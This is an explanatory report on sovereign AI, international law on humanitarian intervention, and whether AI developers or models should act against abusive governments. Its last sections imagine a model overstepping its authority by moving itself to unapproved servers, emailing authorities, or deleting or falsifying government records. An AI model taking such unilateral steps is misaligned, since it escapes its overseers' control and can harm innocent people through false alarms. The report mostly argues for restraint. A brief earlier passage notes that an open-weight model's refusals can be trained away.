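A country doesn't need a frontier model for every task. A much weaker one may be enough to sort letters sent to a tax office. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* recommends open-weight models for places where data can't leave the country and a third-party cloud can't be used. A government could therefore use a foreign service for tourist information and keep a local model ready for benefit payments, where a sudden loss of service would do far more harm.

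### India's national programme

India is trying to build more of the system itself. Singh and Sengupta put the cost of its IndiaAI Mission at 10,000 crore rupees, or about US$1.14 billion. The money supports national computing infrastructure and private companies' work on open, multilingual tools.

India's IT ministry chose the start-up Sarvam AI to develop the country's first indigenous foundation model, a general model that others can adapt for many uses. The government gave the company access to 4,096 Nvidia chips. Sarvam trains mainly on Indian data and sells voice assistants, among other products. It promises to process an Indian user's voice on Indian servers, under Indian law and in the user's own language.

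In May 2025 Sarvam released Sarvam-M, which it had adapted from an open-weight model by the French company Mistral. Sarvam-M scored 20% higher on average than the original on Indian-language tests. Sarvam rated it as comparable overall to Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's much larger Llama 3.3 70B. In February 2026 the company released two models it had trained from scratch, the larger of which has 105 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights).

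The Sarvam-M results show that a small company can considerably improve a foreign model's performance in Indian languages. But they compare Sarvam-M with other open models, so they don't show whether it would answer a farmer who writes in Marathi better than the best GPT or Gemini model. The evidence from Singapore that regional models can compete is more direct. Yew and colleagues cite a report that SEA-LION, a government-backed family of models, outperformed leading companies' models in Indonesian languages.

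Better language skills don't guarantee local values, as *Fluent but Foreign* found for earlier Indian models. The two models Sarvam trained from scratch would need their own test.

Singh and Sengupta use a mathematical model to explain why spending on only one layer gives disappointing results. They score data (D), computing (C), control over models (M) and alignment with local norms (N) from 0 to 1, then combine the scores using weights that reflect a government's priorities. The score for control over models is:

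M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

Here x is spending on models, a is how productive that spending is, and θ is how much data and computing reinforce each other. If θ is 0.4, a country with scores of 0.9 for data and 0.3 for computing gains 0.108 from the last term. A country with 0.6 for each gains 0.144, a third more, although its two scores add up to the same total. If either score is zero, the gain from this term is also zero.

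In the equations, the benefits of openness to other countries level off while the risks keep rising steadily, so the best policy is often somewhere between isolation and complete openness. Governments would have to choose the weights and estimate the other numbers, so the equations are a way to organise a judgement and don't measure anything.

Singh and Sengupta see India as having a foothold in data, computing and norms but weaker control over models. They recommend investing in data and computing together, and they warn that India lacks a coordinated way to update models and correct bias after release. A country that pays to train a model also needs someone responsible for maintaining it.

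The formula also doesn't account for who chose the local norms, so a higher score for them counts as more sovereignty whether the public or a minister chose them.

### Losing the foreign developer's limits

A foreign developer's control can sometimes protect people from their own government. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance or systems that automatically decide whether someone meets the legal standard for arrest. It may narrow, suspend or end a partnership with a government whose conduct persistently conflicts with these principles.

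A police force that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can train the model to stop refusing requests, and no foreign company can read its logs or cut off its access. Local control thus removes a foreign developer's protections against misuse along with its unwanted influence.

The protections are weaker than they sound. OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so it could allow surveillance that a repressive law authorises. OpenAI also decides what counts as a violation, and it has a commercial interest in keeping its customers. Even so, when a government needs a foreign company's cooperation, that company is one more party that could refuse.

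Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, warns in *Freedom on the Net 2025* that authoritarian governments could use sovereign AI to censor and surveil their people and isolate them from the global internet. Thailand's national science agency released a model called Pathumma to "understand Thai context and culture". Freedom House sees a risk that such projects will treat state censorship as part of local culture.

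Vietnam and China already require chatbots to follow their Communist parties' lines on sensitive subjects. The UAE has long used surveillance tools against human rights defenders. American officials have scrutinised G42, OpenAI's partner there, for its apparent ties to surveillance and spyware companies.

Most of this evidence concerns governments' laws and past conduct, which give good reason to expect abuse. But Freedom House gives no test results showing that Pathumma censors criticism of the king. Just Security describes a November 2025 test by Gazzetta, a media research lab. DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about labour organising in China than Gemini or ChatGPT but suppressed it more aggressively, so a model's detailed knowledge of a country may not reach the people who live there.

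A national model could also make it easier for a government to cut its people off from the internet. Iran announced a national AI platform in March 2025, and a senior scientist on the project said it was designed to work even if the country lost its connection to the global internet. Just Security notes that this might be a response to sanctions as well as a tool of censorship.

Such a platform could be useful to the Iranian authorities during an internet shutdown. According to Freedom House's next annual report, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the authorities cut most Iranians off from the internet for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026. By May, providers were selling connections to the global internet at five times the usual price to people who agreed to surveillance. A national chatbot could be the only one most people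 can reach during a shutdown like this. It could help a hospital keep working, but patients would have no independent source to check its answers against.

### A government's control and a people's control

Yew and colleagues point out that sovereignty once belonged to the ruler, and that the eighteenth-century revolutions moved it to the people. Plans for sovereign AI can blur the difference between control by the state and control by the people. If a ministry controls the data, the weights and the off switch, the state gains power over the system, but its citizens may have no more say than they had when a foreign company ran it.

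Public support for a government's position doesn't fully settle how a model should present it either. South Korea's push for its own models was partly a response to a GPT-4 answer that described Dokdo, a group of small islands, as disputed between Korea and Japan. This contradicted the South Korean government's position, which most Koreans share. A Korean model could reasonably explain Korea's claim in more detail. But if it left out Japan's claim, a student in Seoul wouldn't understand why the two governments keep arguing.

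Communities within a state may want control for themselves. Since 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted rights to own, control, access and possess their data, against the federal government as well as companies. Māori in New Zealand have built models to help preserve their language. A national law that moved an Indigenous community's records from an American cloud to a government ministry could increase the state's sovereignty without giving the community any control.

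Democracies have ways to give the public a say. Brazil announced a US$4 billion plan for sovereign AI in 2024, and civil society groups there have pressed for human rights safeguards in the rules for AI. Just Security recommends that governments assess the effects on human rights and let affected communities comment, and that the companies that supply those governments do their own checks. These measures are much less useful in countries where people risk arrest for criticising the assessment.

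People in such countries have more protection if they can still use other models. A Thai model alongside ChatGPT and Gemini gives people in Thailand another choice and lets them compare the models' answers. If the government blocks the foreign models when it launches its own, people can no longer choose between them or check one against another.

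## When international law permits protecting people against their own government

A government that blocks foreign chatbots so that people can use only the official one may well violate their right to seek information, but this doesn't give any other state a right to send in troops. Protective intervention is action by an outsider, without the government's consent, to protect people from serious harm. The rules for it in international law differ greatly depending on whether it involves force. States made these rules for themselves, but anyone who thinks an AI developer may protect people from their government needs to start from them.

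### The ban on force and its exceptions

States generally accept two exceptions to the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter: authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence.

The UN Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if it finds a threat to international peace. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. The threat can come from a crisis inside one country. In 1992, for instance, the Council authorised force to get aid to starving people in Somalia.

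Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs. The state must immediately report its actions to the UN Security Council. A government that massacres its own citizens hasn't attacked another state, so self-defence gives other states no right to stop it.

Self-defence and protecting another country's people are easy to confuse as justifications for war. In January 2026 the Iranian authorities killed thousands of protesters, and in February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. But *The responsibility to protect and the war against Iran* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) points out that American officials mainly claimed self-defence, not the protection of Iranians. The killings could have supported a request for the Security Council's authorisation, but they could not replace that authorisation.

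### Measures short of force

Most ways of helping people against their government don't involve force. Criticism doesn't require permission, and humanitarian aid is lawful if it goes to everyone in need without discrimination, as the International Court of Justice held in the *Nicaragua* case. Driving aid trucks across a border that the government has closed is more contentious. In 2014 the Security Council resolved this legal question for parts of Syria by authorising UN convoys to cross without the government's consent.

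The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. States also impose sanctions without the Council's approval, a practice that Cuba and many other governments consider unlawful coercion. Broad trade sanctions often hurt ordinary people far more than their rulers, so the Council now tends to use arms embargoes, travel bans and freezes on leaders' foreign assets.

Prosecution doesn't require the consent of the suspect's government either. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try crimes committed on the territory of its member states or by their nationals, and crimes in situations that the Security Council refers to it. Myanmar is not a member, but the court is investigating the deportation of Rohingya from there because the victims crossed into Bangladesh, which is a member. The court has no police, so it depends on states to make arrests.

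### Sovereignty as responsibility

In 1999 and 2000, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked governments how they would respond to another genocide like Rwanda's if they considered humanitarian intervention an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty to find an answer, and its twelve members, who came from around the world, gave theirs in *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001).

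The commission argued that sovereignty requires a state to respect both other states' sovereignty and the basic rights of everyone within its borders. If the state is unwilling or unable to protect people there from serious harm, the responsibility to protect them passes to other states collectively. The commission insisted that this did not weaken sovereignty, since states had already accepted such obligations by joining the UN.

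The commission still started from the rule of non-intervention. It compared this rule to the medical principle of doing no harm, and noted that the rule protects peoples and cultures as well as governments. It also warned that rebels might turn to violence if they expected it to bring foreign help. It therefore set six criteria for military intervention. World leaders adopted only some of them at a UN summit four years later.

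| Criterion | The 2001 commission | The 2005 summit |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, happening or likely | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity that the authorities manifestly fail to prevent |
| Right intention | The main purpose is to stop or prevent suffering | Not mentioned |
| Last resort | There are reasonable grounds to believe that milder measures would fail | Peaceful means are inadequate |
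| Proportional means | The operation is no larger, longer or more intense than protection requires | Not mentioned |
| Reasonable prospects | Success is reasonably likely, and acting is unlikely to be worse than not acting | Not mentioned |
| Right authority | The Security Council decides, with alternatives if it fails to | The Security Council decides, case by case |

The commission deliberately excluded many serious abuses from just cause. It thought systematic racial discrimination, jailing political opponents or overthrowing an elected government might justify sanctions, but not an invasion. Censoring a chatbot falls far short of justifying force by this standard.

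Deciding whether a case meets the criteria can be difficult, because each side gives its own version of events. The commission wanted a trusted, impartial body to report the facts, but the obvious candidate, the Red Cross, refuses because it has to stay out of political decisions. The commission suggested relying instead on UN agencies, credible independent organisations and special fact-finding missions.

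### What governments agreed in 2005

Paragraphs 138 and 139 of the 2005 World Summit Outcome contain the commitment now known as the responsibility to protect. Each state accepted responsibility for protecting its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. States also agreed to help each other do this, and said they were prepared to take collective action through the Security Council if a government manifestly failed to protect its population.

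The summit text leaves out the commission's suggestion that, if the Council failed to act, the General Assembly could consider the matter in an emergency session, or a regional organisation could act and seek approval afterwards. It also omits the commission's request that permanent members not use their veto to block protection unless their own vital interests are at stake. And it doesn't cover natural disasters, which the commission had included where many people were dying and the government would not or could not cope.

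Heads of state adopted the 2005 World Summit Outcome by consensus as a General Assembly resolution (Sulyok, 2014, *Interpretative Challenges in the 2005 World Summit Outcome*). It is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it doesn't give any state a new right to use force. States have a binding duty to prevent genocide under the 1948 Genocide Convention. But in 2007 the International Court of Justice said that a state must fulfil this duty within the limits of international law, so the duty doesn't by itself permit a state to use force without Security Council authorization.

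### Kosovo, 1999

Kosovo was a mostly Albanian province of Serbia, which was then part of Yugoslavia. In 1998 and early 1999, Yugoslav forces fighting Albanian separatists drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. Peace talks failed, and on 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia without Security Council authorisation, which Russia and China would have blocked. Two days later, Russia proposed a resolution demanding an end to the bombing, but the Council rejected it by twelve votes to three. NATO's supporters saw the vote as tacit approval, although refusing to condemn an act does not authorise it.

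During the 78 days of bombing, Yugoslav forces expelled more than 800,000 people from Kosovo and killed thousands, while NATO's bombs killed roughly 500 civilians. Yugoslavia then withdrew its forces and most of the refugees soon returned, but many Serbs and Roma fled revenge attacks. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, but Serbia still does not accept this.

The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, a group of experts set up on Sweden's initiative, concluded in 2000 that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it, but the experts considered it legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

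Both reasons are disputed. Critics say NATO's final terms, which would have let its troops move freely throughout Yugoslavia, were designed to be refused. They also blame the bombing for the mass expulsions, most of which came after it started. The Kosovo commission answered that the bombing had not provoked the attacks on civilians but had created conditions that made them feasible. This concession is serious because an intervention must be judged partly by whether it leaves people safer. No court settled the legal question. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the cases for lack of jurisdiction.

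### Libya, 2011

Libya was the first case in which the responsibility to protect was unequivocally used to justify military action, according to E-International Relations' *Whither R2P?*. When an uprising began in February 2011, Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters. The Security Council imposed sanctions and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. By mid-March, Gaddafi's troops were approaching rebel-held Benghazi, and he promised no mercy to those who resisted.

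On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Air strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi within days.

NATO kept bombing for seven months, during which the rebels took the capital and then captured and killed Gaddafi. Russia, China, South Africa and others accused it of using a mandate to protect civilians as permission to overthrow a government. Some NATO members and their partners had armed or trained the rebels. The rebels and their foreign backers showed little interest in the African Union's ceasefire plan. NATO's defenders replied that civilians would not have been safe while Gaddafi's army was still shelling cities such as Misrata. This argument has some merit, but the Council had not voted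 for a change of government, and several of the states that abstained would probably have opposed one.

The extent of the danger to Benghazi is also disputed. In 2016 a House of Commons committee concluded that the British government had failed to recognise that the threat to civilians was overstated. Nobody can know what Gaddafi's troops would have done, and the commission's criteria allow action before a massacre starts. Libya later split between rival governments and went through two more rounds of civil war. The states that intervened may have saved Benghazi, but they had no adequate plan for the country afterwards.

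### Rwanda and Myanmar

Doing nothing can be far worse than intervening. In 1994 extremists in Rwanda killed about 800,000 people, mostly from the Tutsi minority, in around 100 days. According to the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, the UN's secretariat and some permanent members of the Security Council knew beforehand that people connected to the government were planning genocide. UN troops were already in the country, but two weeks into the killing the Security Council voted to cut their number from about 2,500 to 270.

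The Rwandan genocide predates the responsibility to protect, so Myanmar is a better test of whether the doctrine changed anything. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. UN investigators called for senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions. In 2021 the army overthrew the elected government. The Council's main response, Resolution 2669 of December 2022, demanded an end to the violence but contained no enforcement measures. China, Russia and India abstained.

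In July 2026, Myanmar's representative told the UN that the army had killed more than 8,100 people since the coup and displaced over 3.7 million, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *General Assembly*. He asked for a Chapter VII resolution and an end to arms and jet fuel supplies. He represents the government the army overthrew, so he isn't neutral. But UN investigators have separately documented war crimes and crimes against humanity.

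Myanmar plainly meets the just cause criterion. The case for an invasion is weaker because it might have failed the reasonable prospects test. Myanmar's army is large and experienced, and China, which borders the country, would probably have opposed foreign troops. But that doesn't excuse the Council for failing to impose an arms embargo, which would have been much less risky.

### Consent in advance under Article 4(h)

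African states have gone further than the 2005 summit. Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in "grave circumstances", namely war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, so no member has a veto. The same article forbids individual members to interfere in each other's internal affairs.

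A government facing intervention under Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act can't say that outsiders invented the rule to use against it, because its own state exercised its sovereignty in accepting the rule by treaty. It can still argue that the facts don't meet the standard or that the Assembly didn't follow the proper procedure. A state that no longer accepts the arrangement can leave the Union with a year's notice.

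Lawyers disagree about whether the African Union also needs the Security Council's approval. Article 53 of the UN Charter requires it for enforcement action by regional organisations, and the Charter prevails over other treaties. Some argue that an intervention isn't enforcement against a state if the state consented to it in advance. In 2005 the African Union took a middle position, saying that the Council could give its approval afterwards in urgent cases.

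The Union has never used Article 4(h) to send troops. It came closest in December 2015, during political killings in Burundi, when its Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 and threatened to invoke the article if Burundi refused. Burundi's government called the force an invasion. The following month, the heads of state decided not to send it without the government's consent. The advance consent in Article 4(h) had removed a legal obstacle, but presidents were still reluctant to set a precedent that others could use against them.

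### The debate in 2026

The General Assembly held its latest debate on the doctrine on 6 July 2026. Fifty states and two regional organisations spoke on behalf of 89 countries, and the overwhelming majority reaffirmed the 2005 commitment, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). The centre campaigns for the doctrine, and many governments did not speak, so the debate is evidence of broad support but not of agreement on when to use force.

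Defenders stress that the doctrine is mostly about prevention. The United Nations' *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026) recommends monitoring warning signs and protecting vulnerable groups long before a crisis. Rwanda's representative said the main problem was no longer a lack of early warning but a lack of early action. This emphasis makes the doctrine easier to support, but it can avoid the hardest question, the use of force. *Whither R2P?* accuses an earlier Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, of sidestepping that question in much the same way.

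Other governments see the responsibility to protect as a pretext for regime change. Cuba's representative asked who decides when the doctrine applies, and said that sanctions can be used deliberately to create the humanitarian crisis that outsiders then cite to justify intervening. In *Delegation's Statement at General Assembly*, Iran's representative, Aref (2026), argued that the doctrine had never become law and served to justify breaches of the ban on the use of force. These governments have an interest in avoiding scrutiny of their own conduct, but Libya is a real precedent for their objection. The attack on Iran is a weaker example, because Washington didn't rely on the doctrine.

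Critics also complain that powerful states apply the doctrine only when it suits them. Twenty speakers, representing 68 states, raised the situation in Gaza and the occupied Palestinian territory. Pakistan's representative said that governments which once favoured intervening even without the UN were now unwilling to carry out what everyone had agreed in 2005. Many of these critics want the doctrine applied more consistently rather than abandoned. Defenders can reply that failing to protect one population is no reason to abandon another, but this doesn't explain why the allies of powerful states keep escaping action.

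The veto is a large part of the problem. France and Mexico have asked the permanent members to agree voluntarily not to use it in cases of mass atrocities, and 118 states support the idea, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*. The European Union wants the General Assembly to take up such cases when the Council is blocked. The Assembly can investigate and recommend action, but most lawyers think it can't authorise force that would otherwise be illegal.

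### What gives an intervention authority

Narrow grounds for using force are the best protection against pretexts. If bad government were enough to justify force, a powerful state could find a reason to invade almost anywhere. Mass killing is harder to invent, although people can still disagree about whether it is imminent, as they did over Libya.

A collective decision makes it less likely that one state's interests will determine the outcome, but it doesn't guarantee fairness, because the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto any action against themselves or their allies. Article 4(h) is fairer in this respect because every African Union member is subject to the same rule and the same vote. But the case of Burundi shows that governments can also protect each other without a veto.

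The mandate also has to limit what the intervening states may do. Resolution 1973 authorized "all necessary measures", which left NATO to decide which measures were necessary, and it set no expiry date. Ending the authority would have required another resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed. If the authority had expired after 90 days, renewing it would have required nine votes, and Russia or China could have vetoed the renewal.

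Later in 2011 Brazil's "responsibility while protecting" proposal called for the Council to monitor how states carry out such mandates and hold them to account. The Council never adopted it as a standing procedure. Britain's parliamentary inquiry into Libya came five years after the war and examined only Britain's decisions. A review during the operation would have been more useful, because the Council could still have changed or ended the mandate.

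## Whether AI developers and AI systems should intervene to protect people

States that want to protect people in another country can put a proposal to the Security Council, but an AI company that finds a customer preparing a massacre has no such body to ask. International law doesn't forbid most of what the company might do, but it doesn't give the company a mandate either. The company's model may process the evidence before any employee sees it, so developers have to decide whether the model should ever act without waiting for a person.

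### Six protective acts

Suppose an interior ministry rents a model from a foreign developer to manage its population register. Militias have begun killing members of a religious minority in one city, and an official asks the model for the home address of everyone in the city who belongs to that minority. The table lists six possible responses, ordered by how much they interfere with the government's control of its own affairs.

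| Act | If the developer decides | If the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help with abuse | Bans the use and trains the model to decline it | Declines to produce the list |
| Warn the person at risk | Notifies users it believes the government is targeting | Warns the user it is talking to |
| Keep a service available against the government's wishes | Defies a blocking order or helps users get around it | Moves to a server or channel that nobody approved |
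| Report to an outside body | Sends evidence to investigators after staff review it | Emails a court, a journalist or the police |
| Withdraw service from the government | Suspends the ministry's account | Stops all work for the ministry |
| Act inside the government's systems | Enters the register and deletes the addresses | Uses the access it already has to delete or falsify them |

The order is only rough. Keeping a banned service running can get its users arrested, while suspending one police unit's account may hurt nobody else.

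Refusing is the easiest option to justify because it leaves the government where it would have been without the model, and no state has a general right to a foreign company's help. Falsifying the addresses is harder to justify because it deceives the ministry and could send the militias to someone else's home.

A model can usually warn only the person using it. If a woman from the minority asks for help with the ministry's registration form, the model can tell her that killers in Rwanda used identity cards to pick out Tutsi. A developer can reach more people. Apple has warned users in more than 150 countries that spyware may have targeted their phones.

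A developer can consult lawyers and people who know the country before it intervenes, and a named person can be held responsible for the result. A model often has only the conversation and a few files, which the customer may have chosen, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once.

### Unjust laws

A decree may require the ministry to draw up the list. Supporters of law-following AI want agents to refuse illegal orders, but that doesn't help much if the government has made the order legal.

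Kolt and colleagues argue that a robustly aligned system clearly would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less certain about laws that are unfair without being openly immoral, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. If models refused to calculate taxes they thought unjust, two people with the same income could owe different amounts because their tax offices had rented different models. Kolt and colleagues warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could make the law less clear and less equally applied, and eventually erode the rule of law.

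Prosecutors and judges also use discretion. But a defendant can appeal a judge's decision, and one judge's mistake doesn't affect every case in the country on the same day.

Strict obedience to the law can also cause harm. The law excuses some violations, such as those necessary in an emergency, and people have sometimes been right to break it. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig, and the local authorities held back the forces they had assembled. If AI systems replaced such forces and followed every lawful order, they would act against the marchers whenever lawfully ordered to, with no person among them who could refuse.

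Kolt and colleagues suggest human rights law as a possible answer. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, similarly recommend that Anthropic tie the undefined ethical terms in its constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN's Guiding Principles.

This answer works well for the worst laws. The bans on genocide and slavery are among the few rules that no treaty can override, so a model that refuses to help with either isn't choosing between valid laws. The answer is harder to apply to the tax. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans discrimination, but a tax that costs one group more than another may have a reasonable justification, and courts can take years to decide whether it does. A model that settled the question itself would still be choosing freely which law to follow.

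Human rights law also provides little guidance on who may enforce it. It gives the model a strong reason not to produce the list of addresses, but no authority to break into the army's computers. A sensible rule would therefore be narrow. The model should refuse to take part in atrocities, slavery, torture or persecution, whatever local law requires. It should leave disputed laws to courts and to the developer's procedure for reviewing government demands.

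### Facebook in Myanmar

Companies had to make these decisions long before chatbots became common. By the time Myanmar's army drove out the Rohingya in 2017, soldiers and nationalists had spent years spreading hatred on Facebook, which was the main way people there used the internet. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing Facebook posts could speak Burmese.

On 27 August 2018, UN investigators called for the prosecution of the commander of Myanmar's army, Min Aung Hlaing, and other generals. The same day, Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including him, and removed 18 Facebook accounts, an Instagram account and 52 pages, which together had almost 12 million followers. The expulsions of Rohingya had begun a year earlier. Facebook later admitted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

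In February 2019 the company also banned four ethnic armed groups that were fighting the army. Critics said this silenced one side of the war while many pages that supported the army remained. A company that bans combatants has to decide which ones to ban, and it can help one side without meaning to.

After the coup in Myanmar on 1 February 2021, the army ordered internet providers to block Facebook, and many people used virtual private networks to get around the block. Later that month, Facebook banned the army's remaining accounts, the media it controlled and advertisements from businesses linked to it. The ban deprived the army of a large audience but did not weaken its hold on power, and the army's supporters moved to other services such as Telegram.

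Facebook was more cautious about sharing evidence. In August 2020 it gave some data to UN investigators. The Gambia, which had accused Myanmar of genocide at the International Court of Justice, asked an American court for more, but Facebook objected that US privacy law prohibited the disclosure. A magistrate judge ordered Facebook to hand over much of the material in September 2021, and another judge largely overturned that order in December. An AI developer that wants to report atrocities should find out beforehand what it may lawfully share, and with whom.

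### Starlink in Ukraine and Iran

SpaceX turned on Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine on 26 February 2022, within hours of a Ukrainian minister's public request. The service kept hospitals and the army connected when Russian attacks damaged other networks. SpaceX had the Ukrainian government's consent, but it soon had to decide how far its help should go.

In September 2022 SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, refused a request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea so that Ukrainian sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage during a Ukrainian advance near Kherson that month, leaving troops without communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

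Musk's fear of escalation may have been reasonable. But his decision affected the course of a war, and neither Ukrainians nor Americans had chosen him to make it. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink's service in Ukraine, which gave an elected government more say in such decisions.

Russian forces had also obtained terminals. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry limited service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which disrupted Russian communications at the front. Ukrainians whose terminals were not yet registered lost their connections too.

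Starlink operates in Iran without the government's permission. Iran complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates satellite frequencies. In 2023 and 2024 the agency's Radio Regulations Board sided with Iran. It asked the United States and Norway, the countries responsible for Starlink's registrations, to have the terminals in Iran disabled, but Starlink kept working there.

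When Iran's authorities cut off the internet during the protests of January 2026, Starlink was one of the few ways to get videos of the killings out of the country. SpaceX waived its fees for users there, and the authorities jammed the signal in some areas. The users bore the greatest risk, because a 2025 law had made using the service a crime and the authorities searched homes for dishes.

Iran has a good case that the service broke telecommunications rules. But during a blackout that hid mass killings, people's need for information was a much better reason to ignore a ban than a company's wish for customers. A developer that keeps a chatbot available in similar conditions should collect as little user data as possible and tell users plainly what they risk.

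### Microsoft and Israeli surveillance

A company can withdraw specific services from one customer without leaving a country. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records and found evidence that supported parts of the report. In September it disabled some storage and AI services used by the unit but continued its other work for Israel.

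The unit had reportedly begun moving the data elsewhere before Microsoft suspended its account, so the suspension ended Microsoft's involvement but not necessarily the surveillance. It was still worthwhile, because other suppliers now knew what they might be helping to do.

### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, deals with these questions most directly. It allows Claude to refuse requests as a conscientious objector, even when they come from Anthropic. It points out that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing the others' work. It says Claude should refuse to help with such seizures of power, as a soldier or official might.

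The constitution's absolute prohibitions limit Claude's own conduct but don't require it to stop other people. For example, Claude must never help make a biological weapon, but it has no general duty to prevent someone else from making one. It can therefore always comply with the prohibitions by refusing. When a life is at risk, Claude should also point people to emergency services or basic safety information, even if a business customer instructs otherwise, so it should give at least some warnings.

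Askell and colleagues accept in principle that Claude could report severe wrongdoing to outsiders after exhausting other options. For now, though, they want it to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing" because its judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI system.

The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* says that Claude should put safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, ahead of its other ethical values "during the current phase of development". Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* describes the constitution as the final authority on Claude's behavior, so other training and instructions should be consistent with it.

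OpenAI gives a different reason for restraint in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality for a very large number of people.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) banned uses such as genocide and persecution, and told models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflicted. It also told them not to enforce law or morality, such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. According to thezvi, the update of 29 October 2026 added a section saying that models should actively support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and should flag disagreements instead of acting on them. They also shouldn't get around a restriction indirectly, so a model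 that may not contact a journalist shouldn't ask another agent to do it.

One change in that update could weaken protection. The rule about controlling and communicating side effects now has user-level authority, Infobae reports, and customers can explicitly override rules at that level. A ministry could therefore tell an agent to disregard some effects of its work on residents. The ban on persecution would still apply, but it doesn't cover many lesser harms.

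Microsoft published a draft code in September 2026 but has not yet trained its models on it. Under the draft, the models must never help with persecution or with unlawful or mass surveillance of civilians, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). They must stay within their authority, and may not set their own goals, expand their access or hide their actions from auditors. A model therefore could not secretly delete the ministry's list, even with a good motive. Models must never resist correction or shutdown, and Microsoft would treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*.

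The three companies therefore agree that a model may refuse but should not intervene on its own initiative. They differ on how permanent this restriction is. Anthropic ties its position to the current stage of AI development, while Microsoft wants AI to remain a tool under human control.

These rules protect people less when the abusive government is also the deployer. Under Microsoft's draft, the deployer's policies rank above a user's instructions, so little except the absolute limits would protect residents from the ministry. The model also has to recognise that a request would aid persecution, and the official may say that the addresses are for a vaccination campaign.

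### False alarms and missed cases

Suppose one in every 10,000 cases a model handles involves a real risk of atrocity, and a detector correctly identifies 99% of the real cases and 99% of the harmless ones. In a million cases, it would perform as follows.

| | Real risk | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

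Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, or just under 1%. Harmless cases outnumber real ones so heavily that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Many of the false alarms would come from people with good reasons to mention persecution, such as historians, or aid workers who need addresses to deliver food.

If just one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had a conversation worth screening, the same detector would raise about 12,000 false alarms and 119 true ones a week. If a model emailed the authorities after every alarm, it would wrongly accuse hundreds of thousands of people a year.

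Further checks help a lot if they are independent. A second check of the same accuracy would leave about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones in the million cases, so roughly half would be true. A third check would raise that share to 99%. But three copies of one model aren't independent, because they are likely to misread the same joke or treat the same forged document as real. People with other sources of information make much better second checks.

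The detector misses only one real case in a hundred, but that case could be a genocide like Rwanda's. A stricter detector might wrongly flag only one harmless case in a thousand but catch only 80% of real ones. In the million cases, false alarms would then fall to about 1,000, but the detector would miss 20 real cases instead of one.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user over conversations describing gun violence. Staff considered telling the police but did not because they saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI then changed its criteria for referring users to the police. The company had made its original decision without the benefit of hindsight, and it also had to consider all the other users who wrote about violence and would never hurt anyone.

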